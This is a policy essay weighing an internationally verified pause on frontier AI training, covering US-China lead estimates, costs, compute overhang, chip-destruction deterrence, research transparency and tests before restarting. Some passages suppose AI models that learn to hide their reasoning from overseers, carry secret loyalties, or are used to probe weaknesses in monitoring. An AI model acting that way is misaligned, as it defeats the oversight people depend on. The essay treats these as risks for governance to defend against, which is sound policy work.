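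The nuclear test moratorium supports both sides of this dispute. It began in late 1958 without agreed inspections, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed it for almost three years while they negotiated. But they never agreed on how to check for underground tests, as a complete ban would have required, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1963 the three countries settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the kind that was hardest to detect from abroad.

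Governments therefore shouldn't wait for nearly perfect equipment before a short pause, but they need some checks from the start. To reduce the risk of pausing alone, each would want at least a credible list of the other's largest data centres and permission to send inspectors to them quickly.

### Should governments refuse a slowdown without a pause?

If both governments are willing to pause, the arguments above favour doing so, mainly because AI is advancing quickly and a ban is simpler to check. But making the pause a precondition means turning down any slowdown that doesn't start with one. That makes sense only if the slowdown on offer is worse than no deal, or if refusing it is likely enough to produce something better.

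*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, quoted earlier, estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future under a well-run Plan A, 50 percent under a crude slowdown and 20 percent with no slowdown. Suppose China offers the United States the crude version. If American negotiators hold out for Plan A, they get it with probability *q* and otherwise get no slowdown. Holding out then gives a 95*q* + 20(1 − *q*) percent chance of a great future, which is better than 50 percent only if *q* is above 40 percent.

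But those estimates compare whole slowdowns, and an opening pause would probably add much less than 45 percentage points to an otherwise similar deal. If it added 10 points, negotiators would need more than a 75 percent chance of getting the pause to justify holding out for it. Plan A puts the chance of the whole plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. The odds would presumably be better once China had made an offer, but 75 percent still seems optimistic.

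Refusing a deal would be right in some cases. If American inspectors couldn't check China's largest sites, the United States might be slowing down while China raced ahead. A weak deal could also use up the political support for a stronger one.

American negotiators should therefore ask for a pause first but be prepared to accept less. If China refused to stop training, they could propose inspections, restricting training to a few named sites, and capping the compute that companies use for research. The agreement could also let either government call for a halt if progress accelerated sharply. It shouldn't let the companies decide when that has happened.

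## What would a pause cost, and could it backfire?

If only American companies stopped, a six-month pause might give up about half of the US lead over China, and a one-year pause might give up all of it. If China stopped too, the lead would barely change. In both cases, AI companies would lose money and the benefits of better AI would arrive later. A pause could also make a later race more dangerous, because chips would pile up while nobody was allowed to train on them.

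### The lead over China

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which compares them on an index of overall capability. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. An American government agency tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model so far, and put it about eight months behind (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent difference in performance between the two countries' best models, but a difference in scores doesn't show how long China would need to catch up.

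These estimates describe how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. To judge a pause, officials need to know how long China would take to reach the point where the United States stopped. One advocate of the interim deal guesses 10 to 14 months, which is longer than the current gap because Chinese companies would have no new American advances to study or copy.

The table applies this guess to pauses of different lengths. It assumes that China would close the gap at a steady rate.

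| Length of pause | If China also stops | If only the US stops: time China still needs | If only the US stops: share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Lead roughly unchanged | 7 to 11 months | 21–30% |
| 6 months | Lead roughly unchanged | 4 to 8 months | 43–60% |
| 12 months | Lead roughly unchanged | 2 months at most, and China may already be ahead | 86–100% |

The ten-month guess could be too high. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. During the opening pause, American companies would keep selling access to their existing models, so an unrestricted Chinese lab could keep distilling them. It might match the models on sale sooner than the guess implies, though it couldn't distill models the companies had kept private. The starting gap may also be smaller. If the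 Asia Society's estimate of it is right, the same proportions suggest that China would catch up in three or four months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that labs with less compute can catch up by copying a rival's methods or training on its outputs, but that they could get ahead only with better algorithms and data of their own. China could also pool its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pointed out in 2025 that a country's strength depends on how much compute it concentrates in one project, and that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute. China's 10 percent share of the chips sold by the end of 2025 comes to about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had. If America paused, the Chinese government would have a good reason to put all of China's chips into one project.

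A long pause by the United States alone is therefore a bad choice for anyone who values the American lead, but a joint pause protects that lead as long as covert projects stay small.

The rest of Plan A does not protect the US lead over China. Tom Davidson, a researcher who supports the plan's basic logic, objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan lets China nearly catch up on compute and makes the algorithms public. If the deal then collapsed, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. The United States would make these concessions when training resumed, so it could complete the opening pause and then refuse them.

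### What AI companies would keep and lose

AI companies would keep their current customers during a pause. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Customers were paying for models Anthropic had already trained, so most of that income would continue, but the company would lose the growth that comes from releasing better models.

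It would also be paying for a lot of computing that it could no longer use as planned. It spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). If half of that went to research and training, which is Kokotajlo's guess for AI companies in general, then at that rate a six-month pause would affect about $10 billion of spending and a one-year pause about $20 billion.

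Anthropic could recover some of this money by using the chips to serve customers. Demand looked strong enough in May, when Epoch AI reported that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent during the year. But every large developer would do the same at once. The five biggest used somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so moving half of theirs to serving customers would release almost a quarter of the world's total. Prices would probably fall, which would benefit customers but reduce how much the companies recover.

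The companies would suffer most if their competitors kept training. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If developers of open-weight models were exempt from a pause, customers could soon have a free alternative that was almost as good as the closed models. American companies therefore have a commercial reason to insist that a pause cover China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from.

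### Lenders, shareholders and the wider economy

A pause would also affect investors in the data centres. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May, nearly 1 percent of the world's output. In June, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations would bring in (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Companies that do this have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so a pause could hurt their lenders as well as their owners. About 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, by the estimate cited earlier. If those shares fell by a quarter, the whole market would fall by 10 percent even if every other share held its value.

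Other investors might gain, because lower interest rates would support the value of bonds, houses and companies that have little to do with AI. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) predicts rates of roughly 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent with no AI regulation. The higher rate would presumably come from rapid growth, which would make borrowers compete for money. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $51 today at 7 percent and about $35 at 11 percent. The forecast was published before Plan A and is not specifically about its opening pause.

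A reader commenting on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objects that the essay seems to confuse the stock market with the economy. The reader argues that money leaving AI moves to its next-best use, so over the long run the economy loses only the difference in value between the two uses. This is reasonable over several years, but the first year would be harder because nobody can quickly turn a half-built data centre into something else.

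The financial damage would depend largely on how long investors expected the pause to last. If they believed that training would resume within a year, a data centre due to open in two years would keep most of its value. If they suspected that the pause would turn into Plan S, they might sell at once. Governments could limit the damage by announcing on the first day the conditions for resuming training, though investors would have to believe them.

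### Delayed medicine and growth

Simple economic growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* concludes from this that pausing AI would be like pausing electricity in 1880, because AI would eventually produce nearly all growth and innovation. Alexander supports Plan A but takes this argument seriously, writing in *Introducing Plan A* that blocking technological progress is "historically one of the worst possible bets".

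The comparison with electricity fits a permanent ban better than a short one, but even a year's delay could be expensive. Suppose AI would raise the world's growth rate from 3 to 30 percent a year. If the faster growth began a year late, the world would be about a fifth poorer from then until the boom ended than it would have been without the delay.

A pause could also lead to many deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a one-year pause delayed that by a full year, 5 million people would die who could have been saved. That is about 0.06 percent of the world's population, so a pause that reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points would save more lives than it lost, on average, even without counting future generations. For people who think extinction is a serious possibility, whether the pause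 would reduce the danger at all therefore matters more than the delay.

The delay to AI's benefits would probably be shorter than the pause. Existing models would keep working, and most people and companies have not yet learned to use them fully. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours suggests that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the world over 20 years, about as much as the internet did. Better chips would also let companies run more copies of the same models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Clinical trials would take years with or without a pause. Bayesian Investor expects robotics to continue almost as before, partly because robot makers would no longer have to compete with AI training for resources.

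Work that needs a more capable model than any that exists would be delayed by the full year. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries need such a model, so nobody can say how large this loss would be.

### How many chips would pile up

A ban on training doesn't stop factories from making chips. If companies keep buying them, they will have more compute when the ban ends than when it began. This extra compute, called a compute overhang, could then make AI advance faster than before.

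Growth in chip sales may have slowed recently, according to Epoch AI, though the evidence is not statistically significant. If quarterly sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate given earlier, today's stock of around 50 million H100-equivalents would increase by about 30 million during a six-month pause and about 80 million during a one-year pause. Some of the new chips would not yet be installed when training resumed.

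Plan A would allow a far larger build-up of compute later, because it slows software progress but lets companies keep adding chips. Under the plan's assumptions, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In the Forethought essay, Davidson compares this build-up to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, anyone who started recursive self-improvement would have all those chips to run it on.

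According to Davidson, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an "intelligence explosion" about five times as fast. The table uses this estimate for both the opening pause and the later build-up, though it may be less accurate for small increases in compute.

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with the start | Speed of the explosion | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
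|---|---|---|---|
| After a 6-month opening pause | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 9 months |
| After a 12-month opening pause | 2.6 times | 2 times | 6 months |
| In 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| In 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | under a day |

The overhang from the opening pause is a real drawback, but it would leave months to react. By 2040, an intelligence explosion could be over before officials agreed on what was happening. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start one, and each would have reason to fear that another would go first.

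The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies can research and publish algorithms that the Consortium then forbids them to use, so a country that left the deal could immediately start using all of them.

One reviewer of Plan A doubts that a faster intelligence explosion is necessarily more dangerous, and expects the danger to depend more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion starts. That understanding should improve during the slowdown. Humans and AIs also wouldn't have to go at full speed. Davidson accepts that the added danger depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. If an uncontrolled explosion were already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster would change little. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one.

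This objection is strong against Plan A's later decade but much weaker against a pause of six to twelve months. A twofold speed-up seems worth accepting if governments use the pause to install working verification, but if they don't, they will have made the race faster and gained nothing.

### Should governments stop adding chips too?

Governments could avoid the overhang by storing new chips under joint guard until they agreed on rules for training. At the $10,000 per H100-equivalent assumed earlier, a six-month freeze would leave about $300 billion of chips idle and a one-year freeze about $800 billion. Chip makers and their customers would strongly oppose this. Letting companies install the chips with capped bandwidth would be cheaper, but it would not remove the overhang, because a country that left the deal could plug the fast cables back in.

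Plan A's case for building more data centres hardly applies during the opening pause. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen argues that the build-out is a good idea only if scaling up quickly has large benefits, verification is reliable, and governments can reliably destroy the data centres if the deal collapses. During the pause, nobody is allowed to scale up, and engineers are still installing the verification systems. The remaining reason to add chips is to serve more customers.

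In the years after the pause, Davidson would instead have governments ban new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy trillions of dollars of data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a similar plan, called Plan A*, and thinks tight limits on chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

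A serious weakness of both proposals is that software leaks, so a covert project can copy a better algorithm but not a data centre. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would also matter more if the legal stock had stopped growing. Davidson concedes that extra compute can make AI safer, because developers can then use less efficient models that reason in readable text instead of models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards starting with software because it is easier to reverse. That is also a good argument for limiting new chips during the opening pause, when governments know least about whether the deal will last.

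### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the dry tinder through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach. The United States would build in Mongolia, and China would build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before it lost them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running.

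One of the plan's authors argues that these locations make destruction likely but relatively peaceful, since each owner would destroy its own equipment as it left, without anyone needing to bomb it. Both countries would then rely on smaller stocks of chips kept in "cold storage", in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons.

**Detection could take too long.** If inspectors needed several days to notice a violation, a fast intelligence explosion might be over by then. The cheat might also have copied its new model somewhere safe before losing its data centres. It could have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

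**Destruction could take too long.** A country that was cheating could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend its sites. A third strong country would make destruction harder still. If some European data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

**The other country might decide not to destroy the cheat's data centres.** This worries Davidson most. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation and so doesn't attack. Here the same fear would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, which the plan needs it to do. China would have another reason to hesitate, because punishing the United States for cheating would make China relatively weaker. Under Plan A's projections for 2040, China has a bit more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth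 as much in cold storage. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without human approval. That might prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies.

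None of this machinery would exist during the opening pause, when nearly all the chips would still be in their owners' home countries. But a response during the pause wouldn't have to be as fast. A three-day delay would take up a fifth of a two-week explosion but less than 2 percent of a six-month one. If the other country restarted training during the pause, a government could negotiate, threaten sanctions or restart its own training. Those responses would become less useful every year if compute grew as projected in Plan A.

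### Pausing too early, or badly

A slowdown can also fail by using up resources that governments will need later. One of Plan A's authors argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the number of years. Five years of research on advanced AI, with a lot of help from it, could reduce the risk more than ten years of research on weaker models. The author imagines a long slowdown before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. Much of the safety work would have been useless once transformers arrived. Meanwhile, the slowdown would have used up political support, reduced the leading country's advantage and allowed chips to pile up.

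An advocate of the interim deal is glad that nobody paused between 2022 and 2025, because the models of those years did a lot of good and taught researchers about the systems they now have to align. But the advocate thinks the balance is shifting, with each further advance bringing more risk relative to how much researchers learn from it.

The 95, 50 and 20 percent estimates quoted earlier come from the same author as the argument about safety work. They are one person's judgement about ten-year slowdowns, not about an opening pause. The crude slowdown, rated at 50 percent, relies on harsh compute caps with no exemption for safety research, because regulators can't tell safety research apart from work on more capable AI. The opening pause is similarly crude, since it also stops safety researchers from training large models. That is a small loss over six months, but it would grow if the talks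 took longer.

The 95 percent figure for a well-run Plan A may be too optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent. The two figures are compatible only if Kokotajlo's also covers cases where governments carry out the plan badly.

Political support would be hardest to recover. If voters saw share prices fall and no disaster to justify the pause, they might refuse to support a second one when the danger was greater. Governments can reduce this risk by using the pause to list the world's data centres, train inspectors and test equipment, which would still be useful if the talks collapsed after six months. If they only negotiated, a collapse would leave them with almost nothing.

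The opposite worry is that a pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists lifted, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, and those that may be permanent, such as the bans on human cloning. Alexander points out that AI could reduce other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that the risk from these accumulates the longer AI is delayed. He thinks this is a reason to limit a delay to decades at most, so it is only a weak objection to a one-year pause.

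A pause on AI training looks more like the moratoria that ended than the ones that lasted, such as the bans on human cloning. Few companies lost money when governments banned cloning, but AI companies and their investors would lose billions of dollars for every month that training stopped. They would lobby for a restart from the first day, so governments are more likely to end an AI pause too early than to let it run forever.

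## What should be in place before training resumes?

Governments should decide before the pause begins what must be working when it ends, because AI companies will want to restart training as soon as they can. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, training stops for about six months, but the schedule reconstructed earlier takes 10 months even if engineers have already tested the devices. The restart should therefore depend on tests of the system that will supervise training afterwards, rather than on a date alone.

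### How total research transparency would work

Plan A calls for total research transparency, under which companies publish their research but keep model weights secret. The AI Futures Project proposes splitting data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, and only the models' verified outputs can leave. R&D data centres are grouped on guarded campuses and used for training and experiments. Companies still own them, but American and Chinese auditors check that each company logs what it does there.

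| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Code, training methods and the AIs' written reasoning | People on site directly, and anyone else on request |
| Experiments and training runs | Everyone, through a public log |
| Model weights, some training data and some settings | Nobody, including the company's own researchers |
| Customers' ordinary use of older models | Nobody, if the model runs without keeping records |
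| Customers' use of AI for risky work, such as designing robots or studying pandemics | Safety researchers, who study the records inside the R&D data centres |

Anyone could buy computing time in an R&D data centre and get the same access as a company's researchers. For example, a university team could run an experiment on a half-trained model or ask an AI to search the training records for signs of deception. The team would never hold the weights, and its results would leave the data centre through a shared link that carries about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for bandwidth on the link, and the public would get a copy of everything sent.

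The copying matters more than the speed limit. At one megabyte per second, a thief who controlled the whole link could steal a 2-terabyte model in 23 days, but one who hid the model in 1 percent of the traffic to avoid suspicion would need more than six years.

### How a practice would get banned

In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning while it works. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly. The new AI could be extremely valuable, but safety cases rely on studying a model before its release, and this one would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the AI is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

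*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to ban, only the expectation that practices will be banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think them unsafe. It asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that countries usually sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight about. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to let countries reach outcomes that differ from what raw power would dictate.

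One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The author added that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be an improvement on today. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the critic's point that governments will hesitate to sign a deal without knowing how it settles disputes. Agreed procedures can also fail, as when the World Trade Organization's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

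MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) at least assigns decisions to an executive council, which would start with the United States and China and could add other members. A technical body would run the restrictions. But a council of two can deadlock, and the critic doubts that either country would give a third one the deciding vote.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing on what happens during a deadlock. For example, either government could suspend a new practice for 90 days while scientists from both countries studied it in public. The practice would then stay banned unless both governments approved it. This would have settled the 2031 dispute without threats. Each country could also use this rule to block whatever its rival did best, so the agreement would have to limit the number of suspensions per year.

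### The case for publishing the research

The AI Futures Project favours openness mainly because it expects this to produce better rules. The people who know most about a company's training methods usually work for that company, so they have a financial interest in the answer when a regulator asks whether a method is safe. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in a safety case. A METR staff member writing on Planned Obsolescence adds that outside scientists could find dangers they hadn't thought to ask about.

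Open training code would also make rules easier to enforce, including vague ones. Many AI companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model trained that way could learn to hide what it is doing. Nobody has defined "too much", and several companies have reported training on this reasoning by accident. If the code were open, a rival's researchers could object as soon as a company went too far.

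Openness would make it harder to build secret loyalties into a model. A company or government might train an AI to favour it in a crisis, which would be especially dangerous if armies relied on that AI. Published training records would help investigators trace such a loyalty to its source. But some of the training data would stay secret and could contain the hidden instructions, so auditors would need a way to search that data too.

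Finally, companies would have less reason to race. Suppose a company could make its models more capable by letting them reason in numbers that nobody can read. If rivals could copy the method immediately, the company would gain little from developing it. One reader objects that even a lead of a few weeks could be valuable.

### The case against it

A covert project would get most of the new methods without having to develop them, and so would anyone with an existing open-weight model. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so a new technique might make one much more dangerous years later.

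Companies might also do less safety work, because their competitors could use the resulting techniques without paying for them. A co-author of Plan A suggests large government subsidies, or rewarding a technique's inventor by letting it deploy more capable models for a time. Companies might also avoid tests that could embarrass them, since they couldn't keep the results private.

Under total transparency, AI companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and might demand compensation, and the United States would give up part of its lead over China. The METR staff member supports total transparency but thinks governments will most likely have to settle for a narrower system that relies on outside auditors.

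Privacy is another weak point. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 0.2 percent of today's stock, serve customers without keeping any records. Its author fears that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, and notes that nothing in the deal would stop them from dropping the privacy rules. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work if much more of the use were private. Negotiators should probably allow that.

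The most important objection to publishing methods at the restart is that it can't be undone. Governments could therefore start with private audits alone, and publish methods once they had seen how well the verification system caught covert projects.

### How much would leak?

The AI Futures Project considers two more secretive arrangements. Under **filtered transparency**, researchers work inside a secure area with American and Chinese auditors. Finished models can leave for the inference data centres, and the public gets redacted reports. But the researchers go home, and could share what they remember. **Algorithmic security** prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. Everyone else would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

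One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much AI progress a covert project could obtain under each arrangement. The estimate assumes that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and data, and half from more training compute. A covert project can learn the algorithms from publications or leaks, but it benefits from someone else's training compute only if it steals the resulting weights.

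| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Calculation | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The table labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent as the share of algorithmic progress "defended", but its totals work only if those are the shares leaked. If they were the shares defended, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 percent, and the most secretive arrangement would leak the most. The project's separate analysis of transparency gives the same three numbers as shares leaked, so the label is almost certainly a mistake.

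The totals depend heavily on where progress comes from. Plan A aims to get most of it from compute. If compute supplied three-quarters of progress, total transparency would leak about 24 percent, the same as filtered transparency in the table. Protecting the weights would then matter more. If 30 percent of them leaked instead of 10 percent, the total would rise back to 39 percent.

The project estimates that moving from filtered to total transparency would leak 14 more percentage points of progress and give the public 50 more points of the information it needs to judge safety. The inputs are all rough guesses, and the project says it would welcome forecasts from security experts. It accepts the extra leakage because it thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. The trade looks good only if inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

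### Tests to pass before the restart

The AI Futures Project already requires model weights that nobody can steal before training resumes. A restart also depends on the inventory, the monitoring devices and the rules. The table lists a suggested test for each, with thresholds that are starting points for negotiators.

| What has to work | Test |
|---|---|
| The chip inventory | Factory records and site counts agree to within 1.5 percent worldwide and 5 percent in each country |
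| The monitoring devices | Teams from both countries stage 29 secret training runs in working data centres, and inspectors catch all of them |
| The handling of false alarms | Inspectors explain nine out of ten ordinary faults within two weeks |
| The protection of weights | Hired attackers spend 90 days trying to get a dummy model out of an R&D data centre, and fail |
| The rules for training | Both governments have signed limits for the first runs and agreed what a safety case must show |
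| The dispute procedure | Officials have taken an invented dispute through every stage on time |
| The ability to stop again | Every training site halts within an hour of an order, and inspectors confirm it within a day |

The separate limit for each country matters because 1.5 percent of the world's chips could be 15 percent of China's.

The number is 29 because inspectors who missed one secret run in ten would have only a 5 percent chance (0.9²⁹) of catching them all. A perfect score would be good evidence that inspectors catch more than 90 percent of such attempts, but weak evidence that they would catch kinds of attack neither team had thought of.

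Each country could first restart training at one R&D campus, once that campus passed its tests, and leave the rest of its data centres running existing models. Companies would have less reason to lobby against the tests if passing them let some training begin. Inspectors could also learn from the first campuses before they had to supervise dozens.

Scher and colleagues list much stricter possible conditions for lifting restrictions, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions make sense for building superintelligence, but applying them to the first limited training runs would extend a pause of months to many years. Governments would also have to decide whose agreement counts as a consensus.

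### How the nuclear test moratorium ended

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium shows what can happen when a freeze has an end date but no rule for what follows. Time magazine reported that the United States and Britain promised to stop testing for one year if, among other conditions, the Soviet Union set off no detectable explosions. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, but the moratorium survived.

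When the year ended, negotiators still hadn't agreed on inspections, and Eisenhower gave them until December 31, 1959. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, already wanted the United States to start testing again, perhaps underground. Two days before the deadline, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country was "free to resume" tests but would announce its intention first. None of the three countries resumed testing for the next 20 months, but only because each government was reluctant to be the first to break the freeze.

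The negotiators nearly succeeded in the spring of 1960. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the main questions left were how many inspections each country would accept and how long a halt to small underground tests would last. On May 1, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes for a deal at that month's summit in Paris disappeared. Military leaders in both countries kept pushing for new tests.

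The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out 31 tests in three months, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States followed with underground tests within weeks, but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 25, 1962.

Better monitoring might have helped, because Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviets had been testing underground in secret. But it wouldn't have prevented the quarrels over Berlin and the spy plane. An AI pause would face similar shocks, so the agreement should make it hard for either side to leave suddenly.

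### Who decides when the pause is over?

Under automatic resumption, training restarts on a fixed date unless both governments agree to extend the pause. Investors would like the certainty, but a government that wanted to train could wait for the date, and training would restart even if the monitoring devices had failed every test.

Under automatic extension, the pause continues until both governments agree to end it, so training doesn't resume just because talks have stalled. However, either government could block the restart indefinitely, and one with a successful covert project would have a strong reason to do so.

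The governments could also set no conditions in advance and decide jointly, when the time comes, whether to resume training. This would give them the most freedom, but if they disagreed, nobody would know whether the pause still applied, as was roughly the case after 1959.

The opening pause should probably extend automatically, preferably by about 90 days at a time. Another 90 days would be expensive, but restarting without working checks could waste what the pause had achieved. A joint technical team could make a veto harder to abuse by publishing the test results, since a government that still refused to restart would then have to explain why.

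The agreement also needs terms for withdrawal. Under *Article XV* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty would last indefinitely, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Governments are unlikely to accept these terms for a pause shorter than the notice period. A 90-day notice period, with inspectors still in place, would be easier to accept and would prevent a surprise like the Soviet Union's resumption of nuclear testing in September 1961.

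### The case for stopping much longer

Some people don't think passing these tests would make it safe to restart. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a statement by Nate Soares of MIRI, who calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work. He expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and he doubts that people would listen. He hopes Plan A would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

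Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten later. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is. They don't want to rely on AI to do the alignment research, because early systems may not be good enough and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people used it, which needs more intrusive checks than a ban on training. The opening pause would have the same problem, since existing models keep running throughout it.

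One reader of the scenario proposed reducing the supply of chips by destroying many existing ones, along with the factories and machines that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough to break the deal. Their own proposal keeps the chips, mainly because they expect governments to accept that more readily.

One of Plan A's authors thinks dismantling the chip industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but worries about covert projects. If everyone else had stopped, a project with 100,000 hidden chips might make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient in a decade and get close to automating AI research. A supporter of cutting the chip supply replies that hidden stocks would probably shrink as chips wore out, staff revealed them or owners sold them to buy-back programmes.

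A few people want to restrict ideas as well. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed allowing only researchers with security clearances to learn advanced methods, and making it a crime to spread them. An author was open to this if it became politically possible, but warned that the public would find it harder to judge AI risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it without the other knowing.

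### Would a longer stop hold?

Plan A's main argument against a long stop is that the deal might not last. It gives a 35 to 40 percent chance of failure or serious decline within the first five years and a 50 percent chance within ten, which Friedman quotes as roughly 48 percent. These estimates imply a risk of about 9 percent a year at first and 4 percent a year later. A one-year pause would therefore have about a 9 percent chance of failing before it ended. If the later rate continued, a deal that reached its tenth year would have about a two-thirds chance of reaching its twentieth.

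A collapse of the deal would waste more of the time gained under Plan S than under Plan A, because researchers would have had only old models to work with. One author guesses that a Plan S deal would also be more likely to fail, because countries would lack better AI, which could help them build technology that keeps the deal stable. The author isn't confident, since faster progress could also make the deal less stable.

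The estimate also supports the other side, because the chips added under Plan A would speed up a renewed race unless mutually assured compute destruction worked.

Past arms treaties give some reason to expect a formal treaty to last longer than ten years. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019, and the authors note that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about 30. The test moratorium, which had no treaty behind it, lasted less than three. These precedents may be too optimistic, because AI companies would press harder to restart than missile makers did. They still suggest that a pause would be much safer as part of a signed agreement than as an informal promise.

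Governments can begin the pause before choosing between Plan A and a longer stop, because automatic extension would continue the pause if the tests failed or if researchers found the kind of evidence Soares expects. Publishing research or building many more chips would be much harder to reverse, so governments should put off both until the first supervised training runs have gone well.
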